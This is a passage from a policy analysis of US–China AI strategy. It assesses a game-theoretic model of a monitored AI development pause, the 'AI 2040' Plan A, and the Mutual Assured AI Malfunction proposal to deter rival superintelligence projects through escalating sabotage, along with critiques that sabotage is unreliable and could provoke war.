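Controls on chips for China may therefore help a pause in one way and undermine it in another. By keeping China's compute low, they give the United States longer to respond to a Chinese breakout. But if they also make the United States likely to win a race, China has less to gain from an equal pause and more reason to cheat. Gan calculates these effects separately, so the model doesn't show which is larger.

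### How far to trust the model

The shrinking window is a more reliable result than month 18.9. If compute keeps growing while capabilities stand still, a later breakout will generally be faster. The month 18.9 figure depends on payoffs that Gan made up, since no evidence shows how much a government values survival or control.

The cost of monitoring is equally uncertain. In the example, it takes up 57% of each country's gain from cooperating on the first day, but Gan chose that cost as an illustration. It covers only resources and leaves out the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. The monitoring needed doubles between the first day and month 24, and the exposure of secrets would probably increase with it, so generals could find a pause intolerable well before it became unaffordable.

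The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. The follower wins by overtaking the leader's halted AI, perhaps because it can use its advantage at once in a cyberattack. If winning instead means being first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the follower's breakout fails. In the main example, a leader that did nothing for 36 months would still build it first, in month 39.6, because the follower can't copy once it is ahead and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The leader might then be the country more worth watching, but the main example simply assumes that the leader's breakout would take 12 months to become decisive.

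Even when monitoring is good enough for a pause to hold, both countries may race. If a country expects its rival to cheat, its average payoff from pausing is only about 0.73 at the start, before monitoring costs, compared with 1.0 from racing. At the minimum level of monitoring, complying and cheating have the same payoff if the rival is certain to comply, so any doubt makes cheating the better choice. With the most monitoring the countries would pay for, a government would comply if it thought its rival was at least 36% likely to do so. Extra monitoring gives some protection against mistrust, but at that level its cost cancels out everything the countries gain from the agreement.

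Cooperation can fail if a race seems too dangerous or not dangerous enough. Gan also tried the risks from the model of AI development, which are 80% in a race and 2.3% during a 36-month joint pause. Cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, racing is so dangerous that a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After several months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible. When the risk of full-speed development is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

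The model covers only one round of decisions, so a country has no future agreements to lose by cheating. It also leaves out cheaper monitoring methods that might appear during the pause. Both omissions make it too pessimistic. But it is too optimistic in assuming that every finding is true and seen by both sides, because in practice a false alarm could end an agreement that both countries were keeping.

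### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a much longer pause. It presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a detailed story. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They make AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres throughout.

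A pause of 60 months is more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. Extending the calculation to month 59 gives a response window of about 1.2 months, and monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of the baseline for cooperation to last that long. The comparison is rough because it requires compute to grow about a thousandfold in five years, which is very unlikely. Gan's pause also starts at an earlier stage, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering but not outperform the best human scientists.

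Plan A would probably shorten the window by letting companies everywhere catch up, which makes the rivals more alike, and by publishing research, which makes copying easier. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates that secret projects could use 38% of all progress if research were public, but only 7% under the tightest secrecy considered. The same co-author defends openness because outside experts could then check whether the safety rules work and no single company could keep a secret lead. That is a reasonable trade if openness also makes cheating much easier to detect.

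Plan A also allows compute to keep growing, so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods. The co-author calls this extra compute "dry tinder", because it would make any later race faster. The plan's remedy, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction, is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia, beside China, and for China to build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on smaller stores agreed in advance.

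This would remove much of the reason to race after a collapse if both governments destroyed the chips. They would have to do so during a crisis, when each had most reason to keep them, and Mongolia and Canada would have to accept the risk of being next to the target. It would also do little about hidden chips. A member of the project estimates that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If that share stayed constant while the total grew tenfold, so would the hidden project.

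In the plan's story, cheating becomes harder once AI lie detectors become reliable in 2037, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan. That would be about two years into the pause, slightly after cooperation fails in Gan's main example. Officials could then be asked to prove that they weren't cheating, and refusal would look suspicious. But lie detection by brain scan is still unproven outside the laboratory, so signing a five-year agreement that depends on it would be unwise.

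The co-author estimates a risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal or is about to, and cites another member's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, that would be about 29% over five years. These are personal judgements, but they point to a danger that Gan's model leaves out. A new president or a war over Taiwan could end the pause even if inspectors had found every hidden chip.

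## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage

In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival breaking a pause responds by racing again, but it could instead try to stop the rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear attack during the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

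### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens the survival of a government that is behind. The rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the AI, which could then destroy everyone. They therefore expect the government to attack the project rather than wait, and a rival that foresees the attack has less reason to begin.

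The clearest trigger they offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

A state would escalate in steps, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down.

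Hendrycks and colleagues think that the incentive to sabotage already exists, but that governments would have to keep the arrangement stable by discussing which projects each finds intolerable, building large data centres far from cities, and not fortifying them. Inspections would help each side distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots.

Deterrence by threat of sabotage is both a prediction and a recommendation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the two and estimates the probability of the prediction, assuming the United States leads and China makes the threats. It gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, it gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying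 these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence succeeds. The same numbers imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States doesn't back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they imply two dangerous confrontations for every three successes.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack to prevent a rival from gaining a capability.

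| | Nuclear deterrence | Threat of AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What it should prevent | Use of a weapon | Completion of a project |
| When the threatening state acts | After an attack | Before the rival finishes |
| What triggers action | A missile launch or explosion | A judgement about research progress |
| What keeps the balance stable | Weapons that survive a first strike | Projects that remain open to attack |

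*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses part of this contrast mathematically. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D the damage from retaliation, and I the attacker's initial cost. Striking first breaks even when the prize is worth

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 102 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and 910 if the chance is 10%. Hiding missiles in submarines helps keep the peace by lowering π, the strike's chance of success. In the paper's version of an AI race, the loser can't retaliate, so waiting isn't safe.

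In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the US think tank RAND, objects that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. He argues that peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics are applying the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who sabotaged its project, and that it needs to last only some years, until states can move to a more stable system with better verification. They compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is closer but less reassuring, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response. In 1963 and 1964, American officials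 considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it, even though China couldn't have struck back at American cities. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a better nuclear parallel for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It limited missile defences so that both superpowers remained vulnerable, much as Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable. But the treaty left each side able to retaliate, so neither had a good reason to exploit the other's vulnerability by attacking first.

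The case for sabotage also depends heavily on whether superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that to gain lasting dominance, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would be technically demanding. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable a rival's arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. If he is right, a country behind in AI would keep its most important protection and have less need for sabotage, which nuclear weapons also make more dangerous.

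### Seeing a project and agreeing on a trigger

Frontier AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily, but their size doesn't show how close a project is to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed much less hardware than their American competitors. Work may also be spread over many companies and sites.

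Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. Spies would notice 90% of the time if it were, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it weren't. About two thirds of alarms would be false. Waiting for better evidence could be fatal if a breakthrough took only weeks, so a frightened government might attack anyway. Closer spying would reduce the errors, but the rival couldn't easily tell whether the spies were checking on its model or stealing it.

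Agreeing on a trigger is difficult because AI takes over research gradually. A developer can automate a little more each month, which critics call "salami slicing". This has already begun, with no obvious moment when a rival should have objected. A recursion might also be too fast for anyone to identify and stop, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty on superintelligence.

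Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a trigger can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The example supports their point about ambiguity, but a rise from 80% to 90% automated research would be much harder to recognise from abroad than a failed power grid.

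Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could instead threaten something easier to see, such as ordinary data centres, but that would be far more provocative.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

Sabotage may slow an AI project without stopping it. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but MIRI says it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. If sabotage damages an AI model, its developers can return to an earlier saved version. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept making progress.

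Sabotage that only delays a rival's project is a weak penalty. RAND researchers, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. In a hypothetical example, superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and trying to build it costs 10, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of success despite sabotage is above 10%. Punishing failure with a further loss of 40 raises that threshold to about 36%. Punishment can therefore make up for unreliable sabotage, but it means hurting the rival in other ways, possibly by attacking targets unrelated to AI.

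Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. That is plausible, but it would slow the race without necessarily preventing it.

### The danger of a pre-emptive war

A state might not dare to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hitting only the largest few might be enough to delay a frontier project, but even one missile would be an attack on a nuclear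 power's territory.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that the milder options, cyberattacks and covert sabotage, could stop working if AI helps developers fix security flaws. That would leave only missiles, and a government might fire one at a data centre it wrongly believed was training the most advanced model. Mazarr quotes an earlier critique in which he and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

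Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives this some support, arguing that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. But adopting MAIM as a policy would add to the danger, because armed forces would prepare for sabotage and might mistake an ordinary failure for the start of an attack. It would also make the planned US–China incident channel less useful, since a government's denials would have little credibility if it practised covert sabotage.

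Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect its own projects by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making AI projects more resilient. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to sanctions and other penalties against anyone who steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure.

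Protecting AI projects from sabotage is the better policy if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, because neither side would need to attack. But if AI that improves itself could give one side a sudden, decisive lead, hiding and hardening projects would make it harder for anyone to notice or stop that process.

### Could sabotage enforce a treaty?

Treaties need some penalty for breakout, and the draft treaty on superintelligence allows sabotage as a last resort. MIRI wants to move the trigger earlier, such as to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. These activities would be easier to detect than automated research, but enforcing the earlier trigger would mean giving up more of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals wouldn't trust a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

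Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the threat could help. If sabotage reduced the payoff from cheating that was caught in time from 1.0 to 0, the two countries would need about 36% less monitoring at the start of the pause. But if the threat also led them to hide their work so well that the same monitoring effort found only half as much, they would need about 29% more effort than without the threat. This calculation leaves out the cost of a war.

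History suggests that states hide programmes that others might attack. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq built up a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Threatening sabotage before a treaty exists could therefore make the treaty harder to verify. It would be safer to agree on inspections first and reserve force for a clear violation.

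Delaney says that supporters of MAIM could advise developers not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing. Weaker security would help criminals steal a dangerous model, even though *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep such models away from terrorists. Inspections could give a rival the information it needs without making the model easier to steal.

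Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour cooperation and are undecided about deterrence. They expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers advance without large data centres that others can attack. Until then, deterrence could slow development, giving researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to agree on rules. But it could also create enough hostility to prevent most cooperation.

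They illustrate their case with the stag-hunt payoffs used earlier. Before their final adjustment, joint restraint has a payoff of only 3, the same as racing alone, so a state never does worse by racing. They raise it to 5 because they think cooperation and deterrence can reduce the risks of AI. Their argument therefore depends on states being able to cooperate successfully, which is much more plausible if states can verify compliance.

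### Why neurotechnology has no obvious counterpart

Frontier AI depends on a few huge data centres, but neurotechnology research is spread across hospitals, universities and small companies, so destroying one laboratory would barely delay a national programme. Disabling a country's AI data centres would also do little to delay it, because a headset's decoder can be small enough to train on an ordinary computer.

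Many of the victims would be patients. The laws of war protect hospitals, and a cyberattack on brain implants could leave a paralysed person unable to communicate.

The threat would also be hard to believe. A government might risk war to stop a project it thought would destroy it, but neurotechnology that makes a rival's pilots less tired poses no such danger. If the government discovered a secret programme to put implants in soldiers, it could refuse to sell equipment to the laboratories, impose sanctions on the officials responsible or offer asylum to soldiers who reported the experiments.
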